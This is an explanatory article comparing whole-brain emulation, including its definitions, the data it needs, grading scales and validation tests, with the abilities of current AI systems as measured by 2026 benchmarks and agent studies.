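# Emulating a human mind on a computer: what current systems replicate and what a full emulation would require

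## What is whole-brain emulation, and how does it differ from AI that acts like a person?

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying the workings of a particular brain into software. The software would reproduce the processes that cause the brain's behaviour, down to some stated level of detail, so it would behave as the brain does for the same internal reasons. Popular writing usually calls this "uploading". Nobody has done it with a human brain. AI systems such as ChatGPT can converse much as people do, but engineers trained them on text and other data without measuring anyone's brain.

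Most of the field's vocabulary goes back to a May 2007 workshop held by the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at the University of Oxford. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the discussions into a roadmap of the technologies an emulation would need, *Whole Brain Emulation*. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts the roadmap's central definitions and reviews what neuroscientists have achieved since. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a plain-language companion to the report from October 2025, Schons judged that no existing model of any animal's brain was yet fully accurate biologically.

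### What a brain consists of

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out its own. Most neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses of about a millisecond that run along the cell's output fibre. Spikes from one neuron all look much alike, so the information lies mainly in their timing and number. In recordings from human patients, neurons often average 0.5 to 4 spikes per second at rest, and some cortical neurons reach 10 to 20 or more during a task.

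A synapse is the junction at which one neuron influences another. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical into a gap 20 to 30 nanometres wide, which makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and activity changes them. This change, called plasticity, is the basis of learning. Some synapses grow stronger for a few seconds, others for years, and new ones form while old ones disappear. A model with fixed synapses could at best resemble a brain at one moment, and it could not learn.

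Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine, serotonin and many small proteins called neuropeptides, that change how large numbers of neurons respond. They act more slowly and more widely than the signal at a single synapse. The same wiring can therefore produce different behaviour in a hungry animal and a fed one.

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. It does not directly show how strongly one neuron drives another in the living animal, and most current connectomes contain little information about the molecules at each synapse.

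The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. About 69 billion of them are in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, and about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. The total is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 count of four male brains and calculated that four brains only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. Another group used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of about 67 billion, a difference nobody has explained.

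Estimates for synapses vary far more. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain, and 164 trillion, give or take 17 percent, for the neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives a range of 180 to 320 trillion for the whole brain in *Scale of the Human Brain*. Dividing the neocortical figure by the 16 billion cortical neurons gives roughly ten thousand synapses per neuron. The uncertainty about synapses matters much more for planning an emulation than the uncertainty about neurons, because synapses account for most of what someone would have to map and store.

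### Simulation and emulation

Suppose a programmer wants to run an old console game on a modern laptop. She could watch many hours of play and write a new program that draws the same pictures in response to the same button presses. Or she could write software that does what the console's processor and memory did, and load the original game into it. The two versions may look identical on the levels she watched. On a level she never saw, her imitation can show only a guess, while the console software runs the original instructions and displays the result, including any bugs.

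Programmers call the console software an emulator, and Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed the word from them. They use "simulation" for something that mimics a system's outward results, and "emulation" for something that mimics its internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description. Zanichelli and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction. By their definition, a simulation given the same inputs and starting conditions as its target matches the target's outputs without necessarily reproducing the processes behind them, while an emulation matches the outputs by carrying out those same processes.

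Sandberg and Bostrom also give a mathematical version. Let x(t) be the internal state of the original system at time t, I its inputs and O its outputs. A rule f updates the state, and a rule g turns the state into output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

The model has a state X, an update rule F and an output rule G. It simulates the original if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the original if its update rule also matches the original's (F = f), up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The relabelling allows a computer to qualify, because a number in memory can stand for a voltage in a cell, provided that every state of the brain has its own counterpart in the machine and the counterparts follow one another by the same rule.

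Taken literally, this definition is too strict for a brain. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until the two courses are unrelated, and even a circuit of three neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's error stay below the level of the brain's own noise. An emulation of a person would then have to stay within the range of what that person might have done, but it would not have to make all the same choices.

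Whether an emulation counts as complete depends largely on the level of description chosen. A console emulator reproduces the contents of memory and the steps of the processor but ignores the voltages inside each transistor, because small variations in voltage don't affect the logic. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Engineers designed it into the console, but nobody knows whether the brain has a comparable level below which the details stop mattering, or where that level would be. If the brain has no such level, whole-brain emulation would be infeasible by their account.

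The console example also shows why some people think a brain could be emulated before neuroscientists understand it. A programmer can write a console emulator without knowing how any particular game works. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly assume that running a complete inventory of the brain's parts, with the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, would be enough to produce intelligence and memory. They concede that some understanding is still necessary, if only to recognise which data to collect and to test the result.

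Zanichelli and colleagues apply the distinction to AI using the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up a plausible answer, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory from the copied brain or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain.

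The wider literature uses the word "simulation" loosely. Neuroscientists commonly apply it to any computer model of neurons, and even Schons uses it inconsistently. In his guide, he classes language models as successful simulations, but in his essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, he denies that they are brain simulators because their internal design differs from the brain's as an aeroplane's differs from a bird's. Under the 2025 definition, the guide is correct, since a simulation only has to match outputs. Models that scientists build from real brain data but that lack important parts, such as plasticity, are harder to classify. Sandberg and Bostrom would call these simulations too, because they also use the word for any model that has only some of the relevant properties.

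### From a living brain to running software

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into recording, mapping and modelling. Recording comes first because it requires a living brain. Researchers measure which neurons fire, when, and in response to what. In animals, they can also use light to switch chosen neurons on or off and see what changes elsewhere. These data later help set the model's parameters, while other recordings are held back to test the model.

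Calcium imaging records more neurons at once than any other method. Researchers genetically alter an animal so that its neurons make a protein that glows when it binds calcium. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires a spike, and a microscope films the resulting flash. The method has followed about a million neurons in the cortex of a mouse. But the microscope typically takes only 1 to 30 pictures per second, and the glow outlasts the spike that caused it, so several spikes can merge into a single flash. Electrodes time each spike to the millisecond, but they usually reach only hundreds to a few thousand cells, and inserting them injures some tissue. Ethical limits currently rule out the genetic alteration in people, so researchers use electrodes instead. In one study during brain surgery, a single probe recorded about 100 neurons at a time.

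Mapping destroys the brain. After the animal or person has died, technicians fix the tissue chemically, remove it, cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick, and image every section in enough detail to show the synapses. Software then traces each neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. Any recordings needed from the living brain must be made before death. Sandberg and Bostrom expected this "slice-and-dice" approach to come first because it already worked on small pieces of tissue, whereas scanning a living brain in the same detail looked very hard. They also mention a speculative alternative, microscopic medical devices that might one day measure a brain from within.

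Modelling takes place entirely in the computer. The modeller writes equations for the neurons, connects them according to the map, and adjusts the unknown values until the model's activity resembles the recordings. The simplest common choice is the point neuron, which reduces the whole cell to one voltage V. In the usual version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, that voltage obeys

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I(t)

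Incoming current I raises or lowers the voltage V by an amount that depends on the membrane's resistance R. The voltage leaks back towards its resting value V_rest at a rate set by the time constant τ. When V reaches a threshold, the model neuron emits a spike and resets.

A point neuron has no shape, but real neurons have long branches, and a signal that arrives far out on a branch can have a different effect from one that arrives near the cell body. A compartment model represents this by dividing the neuron into connected pieces, each with its own voltage and its own ion channels, the pores through which charged atoms cross the membrane. Schons estimates that this added detail can easily multiply the number of adjustable values by a hundred or more, to perhaps 50,000 for one neuron, and each value must be set using data. Modellers sometimes combine the two kinds of neuron. A 2020 model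 from the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle surrounds about 52,000 detailed neurons of mouse visual cortex with 179,000 point neurons, which keep the edges of the detailed part from behaving unnaturally.

Researchers can then test the model by comparing its activity with recordings that were not used to set its values, or by connecting it to a simulated or robotic body and comparing the body's movements with the animal's. A mismatch means that something is missing or wrong, so researchers take more measurements.

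This sequence differs from the 2008 roadmap, in which Sandberg and Bostrom listed scanning the brain, interpreting the scan and simulating the result as main capabilities, but not recording from the living brain. They considered whether images of dead tissue hold enough information about function to be one of the main open questions. Zanichelli and colleagues make recording a full step, but conclude that comprehensive recording of a human brain faces insurmountable physical barriers with current or near-future technology. Emulating a human brain would therefore still depend on how much scientists can infer about function from images of dead tissue. A model would probably have to take most of its parameter values from the brain's structure, using rules that scientists had first worked out in small animals.

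### Two routes, and who is working on them

Two approaches could produce software with the abilities of a human mind. One is to train AI on tasks or on what people have written, said and done. A language model, for example, starts with random internal values and predicts the next word of a text, and training adjusts those values slightly whenever the prediction is off. Repeated over an enormous amount of text, these corrections produce a system that writes like a person, without anyone needing to know how a brain does it. Such a system is called a "neural network", but its units have very little in common with brain tissue. The other approach is to build the software from measurements of an actual brain.

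Progress in building AI that acts like a person is little evidence of progress toward whole-brain emulation, and vice versa. A trained system can outperform people at many mental tasks without copying any part of a particular person's brain. A faithful emulation of a fly's brain would be a major advance in neuroscience, but it could not hold a conversation. The two approaches could still converge, for example if training a model on one person's words or brain activity caused it to reproduce that person's internal processes, but that claim would need separate support.

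Far fewer people also work on brain emulation than on AI that acts like a person. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the aims of brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even when neighbouring areas of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. They acknowledge that such numbers are hard to estimate. An essay by Schons gives a similar figure of a "few hundred researchers globally", but it is hardly independent, since he helped write their report. Individual projects are also small. Schons found about 125 contributors listed on the website of OpenWorm, a project to model a worm with some 300 neurons, after a decade of work, and about 300 members in the FlyWire consortium, which mapped the brain of a fruit fly. The Human Genome Project, by comparison, involved thousands of scientists at more than 20 institutions.

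## What would count as a complete emulation of a human mind?

Researchers have not agreed on a full list of criteria for judging whether a brain emulation has succeeded. The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation research, acknowledged this in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, published in 2026 after a company claimed to have uploaded a fruit fly.

Part of the difficulty is that people want emulations for different purposes. A drug researcher might be content with a model that responds to a drug as human brains usually do, while someone hoping to survive as software would want her own memories in it. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, argue that builders can't settle the right level of detail in advance. Each added mechanism makes the model more like the brain, but also more expensive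 to build and run. Builders therefore have to decide what the model must reproduce, write tests for it, and let the tests guide the choice of detail. (Both authors work at Carboncopies, so this is not an independent second opinion.)

### Grading outputs and grading biology

Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on two scales, each from 0 to 3. The output scale covers what an observer can see the model do. In the table below, "familiar" situations are those that resemble the data used to build the model.

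| Output | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | None | Simple responses to a stimulus | Feedback between neural systems | Complex behaviour emerging from interacting systems |
| Personality | None | Basic traits | Scattered traits | Complete profile |
| Range of situations | No behaviour | Some familiar ones | All familiar ones | Unfamiliar ones too |
| How long learning lasts | No learning | Seconds | Days | Years |

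The biology scale measures how closely the model's parts match those of a brain. The last column gives the grade needed for a "minimal brain emulation".

| Biology | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or artificial | Simple statistical rules | Complex statistical rules or a partial connectome | Complete, verified connectome | 3 |
| Share of neurons | Small circuit | One or several brain areas | About the whole brain | About the whole body | 2 |
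| Cell types | One | Excitatory and inhibitory | Some subclasses | Diverse, possibly with non-neuronal cells | 2 |
| Plasticity | None | Short-term only | More extensive, such as spike-timing rules | Full, with connections growing and disappearing | None |
| Neuron detail | Undefined | Units without spikes | Point neurons | Compartment models | 2 |
| Neuromodulation | None | One modulator | Several interacting | Interacting systems with feedback | None |
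| Time resolution | None, or only "before" and "after" | Hundreds of milliseconds or slower | Fast enough for spikes | Microseconds or faster | 2 |

Excitatory neurons make other neurons more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons make them less likely to. A spike-timing rule strengthens or weakens a synapse depending on which of the two neurons it connects fired first.

None of the graded models scored highly on every dimension, and no one has ever reached some of the grades. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short summary of the findings, describes 12 landmark models as strong on connectivity but weak on behavioural validation.

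### What the minimum leaves out

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) use "minimal brain emulation" for the least they will accept as an emulation rather than a simulation. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies their report, the model must cover approximately all neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level connectome, include a diversity of cell types, use at least point neurons, and run on the timescale of spikes. "Diversity of cell types" is the vaguest requirement, and its most natural reading is grade 2. In the full report's table, the minimum includes only the entries in bold type, according to the caption, although the label "minimal brain emulation" stands beside the whole row of top grades. The website's list is clearly less demanding than that row.

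Plasticity and neuromodulation are not on the list, so a model with frozen synapses, which cannot learn, could qualify. In his guide, Schons sets a stricter standard that he calls "biologically faithful" emulation. It adds compartment neurons, full growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulators, non-neuronal cells and a virtual body. He describes even this as a lower bar for genuinely replicating a brain.

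The report defines a "whole brain" model as one that includes at least 90 percent of the neurons in the brain it copies. It sets a number because other researchers use the phrase inconsistently. In humans, the cerebellum and cerebral cortex hold about 85 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, so a model could omit everything else, including the brainstem, which controls breathing and wakefulness, and still count as whole. The website's stricter definition requires 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume. This makes large omissions harder, but a model could still lack a small, important cluster of cells.

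Zanichelli and colleagues stress that a model can meet the minimum requirements without being accurate. A model with a perfect human connectome but random synaptic strengths would meet all five, yet its neurons might fall silent or all fire at once, as in a seizure. The researchers treat faithfulness as a separate measurement of how closely a model's predictions match a biological reference.

A simulation's size alone is also poor evidence that it is a complete emulation. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) presents a platform for simulating networks of spiking neurons at the scale of the human brain, using magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of individual people. MRI can't resolve synapses, so the wiring between single neurons must come from statistical rules. On the biology scale, such a model could earn grade 2 for its share of neurons, but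 it would miss the minimum on connectivity.

### A chatbot and an ideal emulation on the same table

This example compares two systems based on an imaginary woman, Anna: a chatbot trained on everything she has ever written and a perfect emulation of her brain. Zanichelli and colleagues did not grade such a pair, so some of the chatbot's grades below are debatable.

| Dimension | Chatbot trained on Anna's writing | Ideal emulation of Anna |
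|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 3 in text, 0 in movement | 3 |
| Personality | 2, for traits that show in her writing | 3 |
| Range of situations | 2 | 3 |
| How long learning lasts | 1, or 2 if it keeps notes between chats | 3 |
| Connectivity | 0, because engineers designed it | 3, with Anna's own synapses |
| Share of neurons | 0 | 3 |
| Cell types | 0 | 3 |
| Plasticity | 0, if its internal values stay fixed during use | 3 |
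| Neuron detail | 0 or 1 | 3 |
| Neuromodulation | 0 | 3 |
| Time resolution | 0 | 3 |

The neuron grade is uncertain because the published tables differ. Schons places language models in the bottom row throughout his simplified version, while the report's own table gives grade 1 to the non-spiking units of artificial networks. The personality grade is awkward because the report says a complete profile must emerge "from neural dynamics". This is a condition on mechanism, although the scale is meant for observable outputs. A chatbot could never meet this condition, however well it imitated Anna.

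More of Anna's writing would improve the chatbot's output grades but not its biology grades. Like the diary-trained model's, its responses would still be guesses about anything her writing leaves out. If she has never written while drunk, for example, the chatbot would have to rely on how people in general write when drunk, whereas an emulation with the right receptors could respond to simulated alcohol as her brain would.

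The ideal emulation's perfect score shows that it is complete only if the scale covers every level of detail that the mind depends on. If Anna's memories depend on the states of individual proteins, a model could get the top grade in every row without preserving her memories.

### The 2008 levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom used a scale with eleven levels of detail, adapted from one that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at the 2007 workshop. The three coarsest levels describe the brain as abstract processing modules (1), connected regions (2), or populations of neurons represented by their average activity (3). Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons. Level 5 adds ion channels, currents and voltages within each cell, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. The remaining levels add protein concentrations and gene activity (7), the states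 of protein complexes (8), their locations in the cell (9), single molecules (10) and quantum interactions (11).

Emulations further down the ladder require less understanding of how the brain works, but more measurement and computing power. A level 1 model needs little computing power, but its builder must understand what each part of the brain does. At level 10, the physics is well understood, but the builder would have to measure and simulate an enormous number of molecules.

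In an informal poll, most workshop participants expected that an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought early emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9. Fiala considered level 4 the lowest that could capture what is specific to one person's brain, while others thought it was level 5. The 2025 biology scale largely overlaps with these levels, since point neurons belong to level 4 and compartment models to level 5. It improves on the 2008 ladder by grading each feature separately. Each level of the ladder includes the ones before it, so there is no obvious place for a model with very detailed neurons and no plasticity.

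Randal Koene, who took part in the poll, later objected to how the roadmap had handled the question. In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he said that the roadmap concentrated almost entirely on collecting structural data and did not address system identification, which means working out the rules of an unknown system, a "black box", from how it behaves. Koene considers this problem fundamental to any question about levels of detail, and he seems to be right. A modeller can safely leave out ion channels only after showing by experiment that a model without them predicts the cell's behaviour well enough, and a poll of experts cannot show that.

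### The 2008 success criteria

Sandberg and Bostrom kept the level of detail separate from what an emulation should achieve, for which they listed these criteria:

- **1a and 1b:** an inventory of the brain's parts, and a complete three-dimensional scan.
- **2:** a database that combines the two.
- **3:** a running model that shows basic brain activity typical of the species, such as the slow waves of deep sleep.
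- **4:** a model with the full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn.
- **5:** a model whose activity resembles one particular brain more than any other, and which keeps most of that brain's memories and skills.
- **6a:** a model that can fill a person's social role, such as a job.
- **6b and 6c:** a model that is conscious, and one that is a continuation of the original person.

The first three items are milestones on the way to an emulation. The authors set aside 6a, 6b and 6c as poorly understood and hard to test, and said it was not obvious how they relate to the others. For example, the most demanding form of 6a is a personalised Turing test, which the emulation passes if people who know Anna cannot tell whether she or the emulation is answering them. A chatbot with no copied brain could conceivably pass, even though the numbering suggests that 6a is harder to meet than criterion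 5. A pass would be evidence of emulation only if the builders also showed that the model met criterion 5.

### Grading the measurements

In 2026, researchers proposed judging emulations by the data behind them. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* announced a "measurement-defined emulation scale", which comes from a review led by Ruohan Zhang in *Nature Reviews Electrical Engineering*. The idea is that a model can only be as faithful as the measurements that constrain it. Those measurements can differ in resolution (how fine they are), completeness (how much of the brain they cover) and updatability (whether new data can keep the model current). The announcement doesn't describe separate grades, so it doesn't support a score like those above.

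Zhang's team describes something different, a "digital twin brain" that represents one living person and is updated with new data from that person. An emulation made by slicing a brain can't be updated this way. Slicing could in principle provide very fine and nearly complete data, but nobody can measure the brain again. A living person can have an MRI every month, but each measurement combines signals from vast numbers of neurons. Scoring high on all three properties would require scanning a living brain at the level of synapses, which no existing method can do. The scale is still useful for an emulation made after death because it draws attention to what wasn't measured. For example, a model with 86 billion neurons may have taken most of its values from averages over other people.

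### Three different targets

Emulating "a human mind" can mean emulating a generic human brain, a particular person for a few minutes, or a particular person who goes on learning for years. These goals have different requirements, so success at one doesn't guarantee success at another.

A generic human emulation corresponds to criterion 4. It has to perceive, talk, sleep and learn as people do, but it need not resemble any particular person. Modellers could combine data from many brains and fill gaps with typical values. If a tracing error removed some synapses that stored one donor's memory of a holiday, the result might still be an ordinary human brain. The emulation does need plasticity, because the criterion includes the full human capacity to learn.

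Emulating a specific person such as Anna for ten minutes requires much less learning but far more data about her. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* divides the general problem into two tasks, scanning the connections and synaptic strengths of one brain and working out how neurons turn those into activity. The scan can be approximate for a generic brain, but Anna's memories and habits have to come from hers. Linssen and Koene point out that missed synapses could erase or distort existing memories, much as amnesia does. The model would also need a plausible starting state, including neuromodulator levels, and enough short-term plasticity to follow a conversation. It could probably omit the slow growth and loss of connections.

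Current models give reason for caution about whether an emulation captures a particular person. According to an article in MedBound Times by researchers who build personal brain models, most of these models have so far matched the real person barely better than they would have with a random stranger's wiring diagram. They do not emulate the brain at the level of synapses, but the same comparison could test any claim to have copied an individual. Criterion 5, that the emulation resemble Anna more than anyone else, is also a fairly weak condition, since a poor copy might still be closer to her than to other people.

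An emulation of Anna that keeps learning for years needs everything in the other two targets, plus accurate rules for lasting change, because small errors accumulate. Suppose a faulty rule strengthens some synapses by an extra 0.1 percent each day. Nobody could detect the error over ten minutes, but without correction those synapses would be about 44 percent too strong after a year and about 38 times as strong as they should be after ten years. Real brains have processes that correct such errors, and the model would have to include them.

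### Four tests, and what each could miss

Zanichelli and colleagues want verification to cover behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances as well as predictions of brain activity. Linssen and Koene would add standard psychological tests and questions about personal memories. Together, these proposals suggest at least four tests for an emulation of a particular person, though Linssen and Koene warn that even a comprehensive set would be necessary but not sufficient.

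All of the tests should measure how closely the emulation matches the original person, not how well it performs. If Anna is dyslexic, an emulation that reads fluently is a worse copy. She should also take each test more than once while alive, because the variation in her own results shows how much difference to allow between her and the emulation. Carboncopies warns that a simulated body already programmed to walk can hide the brain model's errors, because it can turn almost any signal from the brain model into convincing steps.

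Researchers can test a model against recordings of neural activity that were not used to build it, comparing firing rates, the intervals between spikes, and how strongly neurons fire together. This can expose technical faults, such as time steps so long that the model's neurons fire in artificial synchrony. In a human brain, though, a probe that records 100 neurons samples only about one neuron in 860 million. A model can also predict activity correctly but get its causes wrong. Two neurons may fire together because one drives the other or because a third drives both, and a recording alone often can't show which.

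**Response to deliberate disturbance.** Researchers can disturb the brain and the model in the same way and compare what follows. Switching off one of those two neurons, for example, would distinguish between the two explanations. The disturbance can be very small. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced a sensory decision. But each disturbance tests only the pathways it reaches, and surgeons can stimulate only a few places in a human brain. A response that lasts a second also reveals little about changes that take weeks.

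**Recall of private memories.** Before her death, Anna could answer questions about events she had never written down or discussed, and an independent group could keep her answers sealed from the model's builders. The model's answers should be compared with hers, even where her memory was wrong. This is the best of the four tests for exposing an imitation trained on her writing, because the answers should not be in its data. The test fails if the answers leak or are easy to guess, so the questions need to be specific. It also covers only a small sample of her memories, and a frozen-synapse model that could not learn anything new might still pass.

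Researchers could test learning over several weeks by having the emulation study a new language or practise an unfamiliar puzzle, and tracking how fast it improves, what it forgets and which mistakes it makes. Because mapping destroyed Anna's brain, they could compare the results only with records of how she learned similar things earlier, and a few weeks cannot show what happens over years. An ordinary machine-learning method attached to the model might produce a similar learning curve by a different mechanism, so researchers would also need to check how the synapses change. Linssen and Koene recommend testing soon after the upload, since becoming software could itself alter a person's goals and personality. But a test of learning has to run for longer, and if the emulation differs from Anna after six weeks, the cause could be a faulty plasticity rule or the experience of those six weeks.

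## Which human mental abilities do today's AI systems reproduce?

The best AI systems of late 2026 outperform most people at advanced mathematics and unfamiliar puzzle games, and in one large study AI was better than professionals at persuading strangers. AI is much less reliable on projects that need judgment over several days, and it still doesn't turn experience into lasting memory as a brain does. These findings concern what the systems produce, and there is much less evidence on whether they produce it the way people do.

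### Ten abilities and two scores

For over a century, psychologists have given people mental tests and looked at which scores rise and fall together. For example, people who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on others, which suggests that the tests measure one broad ability. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is a widely used classification of such abilities, and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a test for AI. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The test covers ten abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100. An evaluator gives the system tasks like those in human intelligence tests and awards points for the narrower skills within each ability.

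| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
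| Long-term memory storage | Name a person introduced yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Recognise a shape after rotating it mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4, but none of them came from speed or from either kind of long-term memory.

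The total can mislead. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system scoring 90 percent on speed earns 9 points even if it can't retain anything from one session to the next. GPT-5's ordinary average is 57 percent, but its geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of its ten scores) is zero because one of the scores is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a simple sum can hide a critical failure and recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

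The scores are also old. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only these two models, and newer systems have overtaken both. Google DeepMind has a separate list of ten mental faculties, which Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) proposed with a testing procedure. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) then announced a public contest to build the tests. For newer systems, the best evidence comes from tests of single abilities.

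### Mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles

GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics on the ten-ability test, but that test goes no further than calculus. FrontierMath Tier 4 is far harder. Mathematicians wrote its few dozen research-level problems for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and each has a definite answer that a program can check. OpenAI reports a score of 98 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The best score at the tier's launch in July 2025 was about 5 percent, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by the technology outlet QbitAI. Few mathematicians could come close to Astra's score outside their own specialities. But the test measures only whether answers to set questions are correct, which is not everything a mathematician does.

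ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system copes with something new. It is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and reach it. About 500 members of the public tried the games before launch, and people can solve all of them. The test measures whether a player succeeds and how many actions the player needs. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it.

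Earlier in 2026, the best models could barely play. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7 percent in one set-up and 99.9 percent in another, a difference that ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes to the software around the model. The lower score comes from a standard set-up in which every company's model carries forward only the notes it selects. The higher score comes from a set-up with OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compress long conversations. Astra still scored 96.7 percent in that set-up with its adjustable reasoning effort set to "none".

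OpenAI had also found in July that the same two features tripled the score of the older GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Many reports later compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, but The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's figure came from the standard set-up.

ARC Prize prefers the standard set-up for comparing models with one another. The special set-up, which preserves a model's reasoning between moves, is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because a person playing a game doesn't lose her train of thought after every move and rebuild it from notes. With this set-up, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals.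 In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported 100 percent for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, again only with the special set-up.

Even the older scores are less certain than they look. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for adaptation, which they test with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player sorts cards by a hidden rule, is told only "right" or "wrong", and must notice when the rule changes. But in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), GPT-5 completed all six rules in every run of an easy version and almost never kept using an old rule. Grok 4.1 Fast completed one rule on average. The two evaluations may have presented the cards differently, so GPT-5's zero could reflect the version of the test more than a missing ability.

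### Long projects

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task an AI can handle. It times skilled people on software tasks, has the AI attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the AI's chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The AI's "time horizon", h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so a ten-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can be trusted with ten hours of work. If β were 1, an AI with that horizon would complete 80 percent of tasks that take a person two and a half hours and 20 percent of those that take forty.

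The time-horizon measure has nearly run out of tasks long enough to test the most capable systems. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level Claude Mythos Preview had already reached. METR (2026) had noted in a progress report that February that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. Time horizons also measure difficulty unevenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

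A more serious limitation is that a program can check the results of most of these tasks. Developers can train AI on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where correctness is harder to verify.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave it to an agent, an AI system that can run programs and carry out a project by itself. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power and web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers, after spending months on the same questions, then graded the agent's results as conference reviewers.

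The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but human reviewers rejected both of their papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible directions, much like those of the original researchers, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial data sets. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their model budget. An AI reviewer repeatedly identified problems that the human reviewers later raised too, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than redesigning the research.

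Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were grading. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways. Both models are older than Astra, so the study can't show what the newest systems would do.

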